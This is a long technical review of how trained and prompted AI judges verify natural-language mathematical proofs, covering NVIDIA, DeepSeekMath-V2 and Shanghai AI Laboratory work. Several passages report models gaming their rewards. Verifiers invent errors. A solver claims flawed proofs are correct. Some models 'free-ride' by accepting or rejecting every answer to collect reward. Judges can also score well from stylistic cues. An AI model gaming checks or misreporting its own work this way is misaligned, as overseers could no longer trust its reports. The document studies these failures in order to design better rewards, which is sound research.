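ProofVerifier beat two prompted judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the team's test set, although both had helped label its training data. A model can outperform the models that labeled its data in this way because the labels are more accurate than any one labeling model's verdicts. A single verdict by either model was right about 75% of the time on the test set, while the unanimous labels that survived the audit were right about 94% of the time, though on easier proofs. Training thus gives one model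 that reads the proof once some of the accuracy of five judgments and a human audit.

This makes ProofVerifier cheaper to run than the panel that labelled its data, but doesn't show that it judges better. The natural test would be to compare it with the majority of the panel's five judgments on the 238 test proofs, but Yang and colleagues compare it only with single models. On OPC, taking the majority of five verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.7% to 86.0%, so even five verdicts from one cheap model did better there than a single verdict from the 32B verifier.

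## NVIDIA's test of what reinforcement learning adds to a proof judge

ProofVerifier may judge proofs partly by their style, and a verifier's score on similar proofs can't show whether it does this. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, tested their own judge for this problem in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025).

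NVIDIA trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model, on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), using GRPO with *DAPO*'s modifications. As with Heimdall and ProofVerifier, the reward depended only on whether the model's verdict matched the label.

### How to score 75% without checking a proof

Mahdavi and colleagues first tested how well a program could judge OPC's 292 test proofs without following the mathematics. They used a small language model to turn each problem and proof into a text embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures topic and wording. They then trained a tiny neural network to predict the label from these numbers. The network was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 when prompted to judge the proofs.

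NVIDIA's researchers also tried a rule that needs no training. It accepts a proof only if the proof contains a separator of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". This rule scored 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1's 61.4%, because of two quirks of the data. Language models often get geometry proofs wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separate sections with hyphens.

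Rejecting every proof would score about 64%, so the rule's score is less impressive than it sounds. The neural network's result is more worrying, because it beat that baseline by 11 points. A judge trained on OPC could get a good part of its reward from the same clues.

The team therefore built a second test from 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers. Two models wrote the solutions, and the team kept equal numbers with right and wrong final answers for each problem. This balance stops a judge from scoring well by recognizing the type of problem, as does Heimdall's filter, which removed problems with only right or only wrong solutions. The team says that recognizing which model wrote a solution doesn't help either. A judge that relies on such clues will have a precision of about 50%.

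### Training changed how strict the judge was

The main proof test has 204 proofs, few of them correct, from three 2025 contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The table shows results for the majority vote of five verdicts under each of two prompts. Under the OPC prompt, the judge should pass any proof that would earn at least five points out of seven. The GIMO prompt, which comes from a system built to solve IMO problems with Gemini, requires a rigorous justification for every step. The F1 scores are ordinary F1, not balanced F1.

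| Prompt | Trained? | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | F1, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC | no | 22.9% | almost 100% | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| OPC | yes | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| GIMO | no | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| GIMO | yes | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the OPC prompt, the untrained model accepted more than three wrong proofs for every correct one. Training removed about three-quarters of these false positives, and the model still accepted about 95% of the correct proofs. Judging by this test alone, the model seems to have become much better at finding errors.

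On the final-answer test, however, the trained judge's verdicts agree with the final answers 53% of the time, down from 62% before training. Out of 100 solutions with the right answer and 100 with a wrong one, it would reject 90 of the wrong ones, up from 56, but also 83 of the right ones, up from 33.

Some of those 83 rejections may be fair, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. Accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always a mistake, though, so precision is the more reliable measure. Precision rose by only 2.2 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs, even though the solutions that pass a more demanding judge should be better ones. With 19 problems, even a gain of that size that was consistent across runs might not hold on other problems.

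Switching to the GIMO prompt had almost the same effect as training. It raised F1 on the proofs to 69.3% and lowered recall on final answers to 15.5%. When the team trained the model with the GIMO prompt, F1 on the proofs fell to 65.4% because the strict judge became more lenient. Training had made the lenient judge with the original prompt stricter, so the two trained judges ended up close together.

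Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mainly calibrated the judge. In their view, the judge learned roughly how strictly to grade and how to spot stylistic faults such as missing justifications, but its mathematical judgment didn't improve. In their summary for the ICML 2026 conference, they write a little more cautiously that training "does not reliably improve" the judge's ability to check the mathematics.

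Response length fits this reading. On the final-answer set, the judge's responses were about 30% shorter after training than before, whereas Heimdall's grew longer during training. A judge that rejects a solution for a missing justification has less to work out than one that checks whether the claim is true, though the team doesn't test this explanation.

Calibration is still useful because the best prompt for one model can be a bad one for another, though training makes the choice of prompt matter less. With the GIMO prompt, the larger GPT-OSS-120B had 94% precision on the contest proofs but rejected more than half of the correct ones. On the final-answer set, it accepted only 2% of the solutions with the right answer.

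Combining the verdicts of inexpensive models is a cheaper way to adjust strictness, however. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, did this with three models that had a reference proof and a marking scheme. Accepting a proof only when all three accepted it gave the highest precision, 85.5%. A majority vote gave the highest recall, 91.2%.

One result in the NVIDIA study, on 429 proofs from ProofBench, is more favourable to training. With a score of 6 or 7 counted as correct, training with the OPC prompt raised F1 from 54.8% to 69.7%, while the untrained model with the GIMO prompt reached 64.3%. The trained judge accepted 66% of the correct proofs and the untrained one with the GIMO prompt accepted 56%, at nearly the same precision. Training may have taught the model something that a strict prompt doesn't, or it may only have made the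 model's strictness better suited to this test.

### The same shift in a larger model

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, tests three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra as judges: the standard model, one trained to imitate written proofs and checks, and one trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs. Each version judged each of 300 proofs eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight verdicts were favourable. A jury of three frontier models labelled the proofs.

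| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 8 of 8 verdicts | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by imitation, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Trained to write proofs, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Neither version was trained to judge with reinforcement learning, so this doesn't repeat the earlier experiment, but training again produced stricter judges. In the last row, where the two trained versions required only 12 favourable verdicts out of 16, they made about the same trade-off as the standard model, so most of the difference between the judges at that level was strictness. The researchers didn't test the standard model under a stricter rule, so the trained versions may still be better there.

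Strict judging suits NVIDIA's system, which searches until the judges accept a proof. Accepting a bad proof is therefore a worse error than rejecting a good one, which only prolongs the search. But even the strictest rule accepted one proof even though an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. The proof relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, yet it received full marks in all 24 verdicts from the three versions.

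### How much the training run could have shown

Mahdavi and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find mathematical errors, but they expect this would take longer training and more data with harder proofs.

The NVIDIA team also considered the labels too noisy for training a strong model. GPT-OSS-120B already agreed with 87.7% of OPC's test labels, close to the 90.4% they took to be human accuracy, so they trained the weaker Qwen model instead. But 90.4% is how often two graders agreed. Dekoninck and colleagues put each grader's accuracy at about 95%, so a strong model had more room to improve than the NVIDIA team assumed.

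Training on problem solving, another possible remedy for a judge that lacks mathematical skill, did not make a model better at judging proofs in *LeanPRM*, as a later section describes.

### Reference proofs, marking schemes and single steps

Mahdavi and colleagues report that it doesn't help a judge much to have a correct proof to compare against, or a rubric, which is a marking scheme that lists what a solution must establish. This is true of the contest proofs, where a rubric raised the untrained judge's F1 only from 37.2% to 39.3%. A judge trained and tested with rubrics reached 56.7%, well below the 68.8% of one trained and tested without them. Oddly, the best result, 73.4%, came from a judge trained without rubrics but tested with them.

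Their ProofBench results don't fit that conclusion. A rubric raised the untrained judge's F1 from 54.8% to 70.8%, slightly more than training did. Training and a rubric together raised it to 76.5%.

On the final-answer set, the "rubric" was just the correct answer, so the judge could compare it with the solution's answer. The precision of the judge trained without rubrics rose to 99%, but that judge still rejected 79 of every 100 solutions with the right answer. Since the answers in those solutions matched the rubric, it probably rejected them because of how they were argued.

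Other researchers' results are also mixed. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges a correct solution, accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points, and the weakest judge gained the most. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They measured how well models' grades, from 0 to 7, agreed with experts' grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53. Providing both raised agreement by 0.06 on average, but every model stayed below 0.70, while two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Some smaller models did worse with this material because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

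Checking a proof one step at a time didn't help in the NVIDIA study. GPT-OSS-120B divided each ProofBench proof into steps, judged each step separately and accepted the proof only if every step passed. Precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4%. Under this rule, a correct proof fails if the judge wrongly rejects even one step.

Choosing among whole judgments worked better. The team noticed that the model often caught the error in a proof in at least one of several judgments, even when it missed the error in most of them. So they had the model compare its judgments and pick the most convincing one. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised F1 on the contest proofs from 63.1% to 68.2%, and precision on final answers from 86.2% to 90.1%.

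### Tournaments between proofs

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a judge chooses better by scoring each proof or by comparing proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs for each of 60 problems, and comparing the proofs in pairs beat scoring by about ten points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* found that scoring worked better.

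Mahdavi and colleagues ran both methods on data from both studies, with two models and eight repetitions. Neither method was consistently better. The ProofBench part has only 29 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.4 points, and only 14 of them have a correct proof to find. The earlier disagreement may therefore reflect the choice of model and problems.

For large numbers of proofs, NVIDIA's researchers combined a knockout tournament with repeated scoring by the judge. With 256 proofs, the tournament leaves 16, and the judge then scores each of these 32 times. This takes 240 comparisons and 512 judgments, while scoring all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 judgments.

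Stopping the knockout early also makes a good solution less likely to be eliminated by a wrong judgment. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which isn't specific to proofs, a panel of verifiers preferred the correct solution to a wrong one 87.9% of the time. At that rate, if the comparisons are independent, a single correct solution among 256 would survive four rounds 60% of the time, but all eight rounds only 36%.

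With GPT-OSS-120B, the combined method solved every AIME 2025 problem in all eight runs. The evidence on proofs is much more limited. The team tested one USAMO problem that the model could barely solve, and the method picked a correct proof half the time.

A tournament always picks a winner, even if every proof is wrong. To grade the tournament's results on two harder USAMO problems, the team collected 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B and had GPT-5 judge them. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was about 85% even though none of the proofs it accepted was correct. Neither providing a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

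One of the seven proofs was meant to show that the number of certain tables is divisible by n + 1. It arranged the rows of each table around a ring with n + 1 places and put a marker in the remaining place. Each ring can be rotated into n + 1 different positions, so the number of rings is divisible by n + 1. The proof then wrongly claimed a one-to-one correspondence between rings and tables. All n + 1 rotations of a ring give the same table, so there are n + 1 times as many rings as tables, and it doesn't follow that the number of tables is divisible by n + 1. GPT-5 called the correspondence and the counting "clear".

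## DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

ByteDance, Peking University and NVIDIA all rewarded their verifiers only for the verdict, and in ProofVerifier's case this also reinforced invalid objections. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that also rewards the verifier's reasons. Their model, DeepSeekMath-V2, writes proofs and judges them. During training, a second judge, the meta-verifier, checked whether the errors the verifier reported were real.

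### Scoring proofs on three levels

Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, which also supplied problems for Heimdall. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and post-2010 problems that explicitly require a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its proofs tended to be short and contain many mistakes, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.

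Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a result from a paper can't get 1 unless it also proves that result. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper doesn't give the number of proofs scored.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that lists any errors, and ends with its own score. Training uses GRPO, and the reward is

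1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|,

or 0 if the response doesn't follow the required format. Because a near miss earns partial credit, an unsure verifier does best by choosing the middle score. Suppose it thinks a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. A score of 0.5 then earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

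This reward ignores the errors the verifier lists, so the verifier can still earn full reward on a flawed proof by inventing errors while giving the right score. Correct proofs don't have this problem, because a verifier that rightly gives a proof a score of 1 has no errors to report.

### Checking the reported errors

Experts rated the verifier's analyses to provide training data for the meta-verifier. An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are invented, 0.5 if some are, and 1 if all are real. Its rating also drops to 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the errors it lists. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings through the same kind of reward used to train the verifier. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. They also trained the verifier on the experts' ratings, so the resulting model can act as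 both verifier and meta-verifier.

Suppose the task is to prove that the product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 24. The proof is that one of the integers is divisible by 4, one by 3 and one by 2, and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. This leaves a gap, because the integers divisible by 2 and by 4 may be the same one, in which case the argument only shows divisibility by 12. The gap is easy to fill, since four consecutive integers always include a second even number, so the experts give the proof 0.5. The table shows the reward each of four possible analyses would get.

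| What the verifier reports | Its score | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The multiple of 2 may be the multiple of 4 (real) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| There may be no multiple of 3 (invented) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the score reward alone, the invented error would earn as much as the real one. With the meta-verifier, it earns nothing.

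As the bottom row shows, meta-verification catches invented errors but not missed ones, because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score reward penalizes missed errors. In the example, the verifier loses half the reward for missing the gap and all of it for inventing an error.

This makes the verifier more lenient towards possible minor gaps. Reporting one in an otherwise correct proof raises the expected reward only if the gap is at least two-thirds likely to be real. With the score reward alone, the threshold is one half. For possible fatal errors, the threshold is one half under both rewards.

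The new reward also discourages the verifier from choosing the middle score when unsure. A verifier that gave a correct proof a score of 0.5 used to earn a reward of 0.5. It now earns at most 0.25, because it must either invent an error or give a score that doesn't fit its analysis.

On the proofs in Shao and colleagues' validation set, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share of analyses rated below 1 must have fallen from 15–30% to 4–8%.

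However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from it. The average could have risen even if the verifier had only learned to word its objections in ways the meta-verifier accepts. Reporting fewer errors would also raise the average, because an analysis that reports no errors normally gets 1. Expert ratings from before and after training would have been much stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't include any. Kong and colleagues, discussed in a later section, trained a verifier with a similar reward and compared its reasons with experts' annotations.

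### Replacing human labels

As the solver improves, its errors become subtler and experts need more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first sped up the work by showing the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, so that the experts mainly had to decide whether the reported errors were real. Checking reported errors is easier than finding errors from scratch, and it is what the meta-verifier is trained to do, so the researchers automated the labelling.

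1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error m times. If most of these checks agree with the analysis, it counts as confirmed.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed error, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

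The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper doesn't give the values used for n, m and k. The table shows how the rule would work with eight analyses and k = 2.

| Scores from the verifier | Result of meta-verification | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Three 0s and five 1s | confirms two of the 0s | 0 |
| One 0 and seven 1s | confirms the 0 | none (discard or ask experts) |
| Two 0.5s and six 1s | confirms neither 0.5 | 1 |

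In the top row, a majority vote would have accepted the wrong proof. As in the NVIDIA study, a verifier may detect a proof's error in only a few of its analyses, say one in ten. A majority vote would then almost never catch the error, but if the analyses are independent, at least two out of 32 would include it 84% of the time. But more analyses also produce more invented errors, so the accuracy of the labels is limited by the accuracy of the meta-verifier.

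If the verifier never detects an error in a proof, the proof gets the label 1, and the next round of training rewards the verifier for accepting it. ProofVerifier's labels had the same weakness, but they came from models made by three different companies. DeepSeek's solver starts as a copy of its verifier, so the two are more likely to miss the same errors.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no figures. The omission matters because, in the ProofVerifier audit, people disagreed with many of the unanimous labels.

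### Why the solver overrated its own proofs

In each round, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier, then trained a copy of it to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. This setup is open to reward hacking, which the section on MiniMax covers.

A solver can often improve a proof if a separate verifier points out the errors. But when DeepSeek's solver had to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. This was probably because the reward depended only on the proof, so the solver wasn't penalized for falsely claiming that the proof was correct. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, since the solver had started as a copy of the verifier.

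Even a reward for accurate self-evaluation may not help at first. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to solve a problem and judge the answer in one response. Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct. This earned increasing reward as the answers improved, without any real checking, which Pan and colleagues call "free-riding". The models learned to recognize their errors only later, when their answers were improving more slowly.

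DeepSeek's solution was to reward the solver for both parts of its response:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-evaluation score.

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-evaluation score comes from applying the verifier's reward formula to the solver, so it depends on how close the score the solver gives its own proof is to the verifier's and on whether the errors the solver reports are real.

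| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's evaluation of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, with an invented error | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with a real error | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with a real error | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error earns a reward of 0.24, while hiding it earns nothing. Fixing the error earns far more, so the solver does best by looking for errors before it finishes. The prompt also encourages honesty. It tells the solver that it's "totally ok" to present errors it can't fix, and warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

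The warning holds only for errors the verifier can find. If the verifier gives 1 to a proof with a fatal error, the solver earns the full reward by claiming the proof is correct, and only 0.76 by scoring it 0. The combined reward therefore trains the solver to agree with the verifier, so it rewards honest self-assessment only when the verifier is right.

Shao and colleagues don't report a run with the final verifier but without the self-evaluation reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributes. NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses mostly the same reward as DeepSeek, but sets the weight on the proof score to 1 and the weight on self-evaluation to 0. It relies on a panel of verifiers to judge the finished proofs.

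### Other models that solve and verify

Other researchers have trained one model to both solve problems and judge solutions, using problems with known final answers. A program can check every verdict on such problems, so these methods need no meta-verifier, but they also don't reward the reasons. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, which uses PPO to train a model on both tasks, with the model judging its own latest solutions. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 74.5% of its solutions correctly, compared with 26.8% for a model trained only to solve, while both solved about 24% of the problems. The model judged much less accurately when the training solutions came from another model's finished run, which supports DeepSeek's practice of training the verifier on new proofs as the solver changes. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model makes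 a second attempt only if it judges its first answer wrong. When the reward for the second attempt also counted towards the judgment before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another try. DeepSeek's solver doesn't have this incentive, since its self-evaluation ends the response.

High accuracy in these studies can be misleading. On AIME 2024, Pan and colleagues' smallest model judged 91.7% of its solutions correctly, compared with 85.0% for the RISE model of the same size. But it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so rejecting every solution would have been right about 95% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' results on MATH-500 are more informative because they separate correct answers from wrong ones. After training, their 7-billion-parameter model accepted 94.2% of its correct answers, up from 57.8%, and rejected 76.4% of its wrong ones, up from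 14.3%.

### Contest results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system starts with 64 proofs and has the model judge each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report errors. The solver writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

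This is the unanimity rule, under which a single rejection fails a proof. If the checks were independent, a wrong proof that each check accepts 90% of the time would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time, and a correct proof that each check accepts 99% of the time would pass all 64 about half the time. The rule therefore rejects many correct proofs, but this only prolongs the search, as in NVIDIA's system.

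Shao and colleagues used experts for some tests and their own verifier for others. The scores for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, come from a chart in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3% of points) | experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part of another (73.8%) | experts |
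| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other (118 of 120 points) | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | 99.0% | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five categories | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | proofs improve with more revisions | DeepSeek's verifier |

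The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on the Putnam was 90. The results are unofficial because DeepSeek ran the model after the contests and arranged the grading itself. The problems had also been public for at least four months, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them out of the training data. A result on a newer contest suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for the high scores. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a later DeepSeek model called Speciale earned 102 of 126 points (81%) on CMO 2025.

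The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence, because only DeepSeekMath-V2 had learned to write proofs that DeepSeek's verifier scores highly. Any type of error the verifier misses would therefore tend to favour DeepSeekMath-V2.

Other model graders have also given scores that were too high. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Speciale graded DeepSeekMath-V2's work on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, with 64 grading attempts. The mean grade was 73.8%, almost 12 points above the score from human experts. Another way of combining the grades gave 57.7%, about four points below the experts' score, so the choice of method changed the result by 16 points.

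NVIDIA's system had a similar problem at IMO 2026. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, while its own verifiers and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* attributes the overestimate to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification.

### What contest scores reveal about the verifier

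The experts graded the highest-rated proof for each of 24 problems from the three contests, and their grades provide some evidence about DeepSeek's verifier. Twenty of these proofs were fully correct, and Shao and colleagues report that such proofs passed all 64 checks. For the remaining problems, the model typically identified real errors in its own proofs. On these 24 problems, therefore, unanimous acceptance was a good sign that a proof was correct.

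Four flawed proofs are too few to estimate how often the verifier catches errors. The contest results also don't show how many correct proofs it rejected, because the experts graded only the proofs it rated highest. And even a mediocre verifier can look accurate when the solver's proofs are mostly correct.

Shao and colleagues had expert-scored proofs on which they could have measured the verifier's TPR and TNR and compared them with those of a prompted frontier model. They report only that meta-verification left the accuracy of the verifier's scores unchanged, without giving that accuracy. Their results therefore can't show whether the trained verifier judges proofs better than a prompted judge, or whether training mainly changed its strictness, as Mahdavi and colleagues concluded about NVIDIA's judge.

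## Shanghai AI Laboratory's verifier against GPT-5.5 on university-level proofs

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a comparison of a trained proof verifier with prompted frontier models on the same expert-labelled proofs. The DeepSeekMath-V2 paper has no such comparison. The proofs come from their benchmark, AdvancedMathBench. One part of the benchmark has 245 statements for models to prove, taken from undergraduate courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a Chinese student contest. The other part has 888 proofs written by language models, which experts with PhD-level training checked from beginning to end.

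The experts recorded the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. One proof is meant to show that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this omission as a fatal error and an earlier mix-up between two sign conventions as recoverable.

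Under the benchmark's grading rules, a proof with even one recoverable error is incorrect. A judge therefore has to reject a proof for a small slip that the experts recorded, but accept one whose flaws were too trivial for them to record. Some disagreements between judges and experts are bound to be about which flaws are too trivial to count.

The proofs are also harder to judge than most. Kong and colleagues had the laboratory's own model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate several times, and favoured plausible proofs that received different verdicts.

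### Lenient judges and strict judges

Eleven models judged the proofs without a reference solution. The table shows four of these models, with scores averaged over four attempts. GPT-5.5-xhigh is GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Prompted judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, reasons graded too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
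| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% | 51.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 51%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught far more errors but rejected more than a fifth of the valid proofs. If half of the proofs were valid, about 61% of those Claude accepted would be valid, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5.

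An independent test found similar leniency in older models. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from 48 experts with those from seven prompted AI judges on more than 1,300 model-written proofs of about the same level. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

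GPT-5.5 has the opposite fault. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of its 95 wrong rejections to excessive strictness. In one example of this error, the judge rejects a valid stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without rederiving it. The prompt probably contributed, because it instructs the judge to treat a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it adequately, and to "judge conservatively" where a step is plausible but under-justified.

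Some of the 95 rejections may also have been right. The sorting scheme has no category for real errors that the experts missed, and such errors can be common. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 olympiad proofs that human graders had passed and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders overlooked in nine of the proofs and a minor one in another nine. Its objections to the other two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. So it is worth rechecking a strong judge's apparent false negatives before training a model to avoid them.

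GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 flawed proofs. It missed an unjustified logical leap in 51, a miscalculation in 15, and an omitted case or other gap in 14. The only flaw in 11 others was a citation of the wrong earlier step, which many mathematicians would forgive.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The last column of the table also reflects the judge's reasons, which another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares with the experts' notes. To get a good grade on a proof with a fatal error, a judge must identify the first such error, with the right step and the right reason. A judge that rejected the proof about the circle only because of its sign conventions would reach the right verdict but get a poor grade.

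This is meta-verification, as in DeepSeek's system, except that the grader can compare a judge's reasons with an expert's analysis, which makes grading much easier. When gpt-oss-120b judged the proofs itself, it accepted 61% of the flawed ones, but its grades for other judges' reasons agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

Grading the reasons lowered GPT-5.5's TNR from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections gave the wrong reasons. Claude's TNR fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%. Claude rarely rejects a proof, but its correct rejections nearly always identify the error that the experts found. TPR hardly changed for any model, because a judge that accepts a valid proof has no errors to explain.

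These lower scores may slightly understate how well strong judges perform. The grader must treat the experts' notes as the truth, so if a judge finds a real error that the experts missed, the grader counts it as invented.

### Good provers aren't always good judges

Kong and colleagues found that models with more skill at writing proofs were not reliably better at judging them. Across the eleven models, on a set of 31 problems, skill at proving had a correlation of 0.78 with TNR but only 0.21 with balanced F1. The researchers explain that stronger provers reject more flawed proofs but also penalize valid ones more often for trivial issues.

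With eleven models, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.21 runs from about −0.45 to 0.72. In the published scores for the full benchmark, proving undergraduate statements correlates at 0.57 with balanced F1 and at 0.62 with TNR. So the overall link between proving and judging may well be stronger than the smaller comparison suggests.

The link with TNR could also come partly from a shared standard of rigour. Kong and colleagues graded the models' own proofs with their trained verifier, which accepts a proof only if eight separate checks find nothing wrong. A model that spells out every detail will do well with such a grader, and the same habit may lead it to reject other models' proofs for leaving details out.

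Individual models show the difference between proving and judging more clearly. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 59.0% of the undergraduate statements, second only to GPT-5.5-xhigh, but had the lowest TNR of all eleven models. gpt-oss-120b had a slightly higher TNR despite proving only 20.5%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from "high" to "xhigh" increased its proving score from 53.3% to 64.5% but left its balanced F1 as a judge unchanged at 76.0%.

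### Training the 35B verifier

The laboratory trained its verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the more lenient judges in the test. Expert labels were scarce, so the laboratory used inconsistencies in the model's judgments to choose which proofs experts would label.

Some of the same researchers had developed this method earlier in *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025). Their verifier looked for the first wrong step in each solution several times. Suppose eight attempts name step 3 five times, name step 6 once and find no error twice. The most common answer has a share of 5/8. Experts labelled the solutions with a low share, and those labels were used to train the next version of the verifier. After several rounds, Wu and colleagues had more than 40,000 annotated solutions, and their 32-billion-parameter verifier reached an ordinary F1 of 83.1% on their own test set, compared with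 76.3% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. The method can overlook an error that the verifier misses every time, because the attempts then agree. Wu and colleagues therefore added a small number of solutions on which the attempts agreed.

Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 expert annotations for the new verifier and trained it with GRPO. They tested each stage on 94 held-out proofs.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, reasons graded too |
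|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% | 54.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% | 59.5% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
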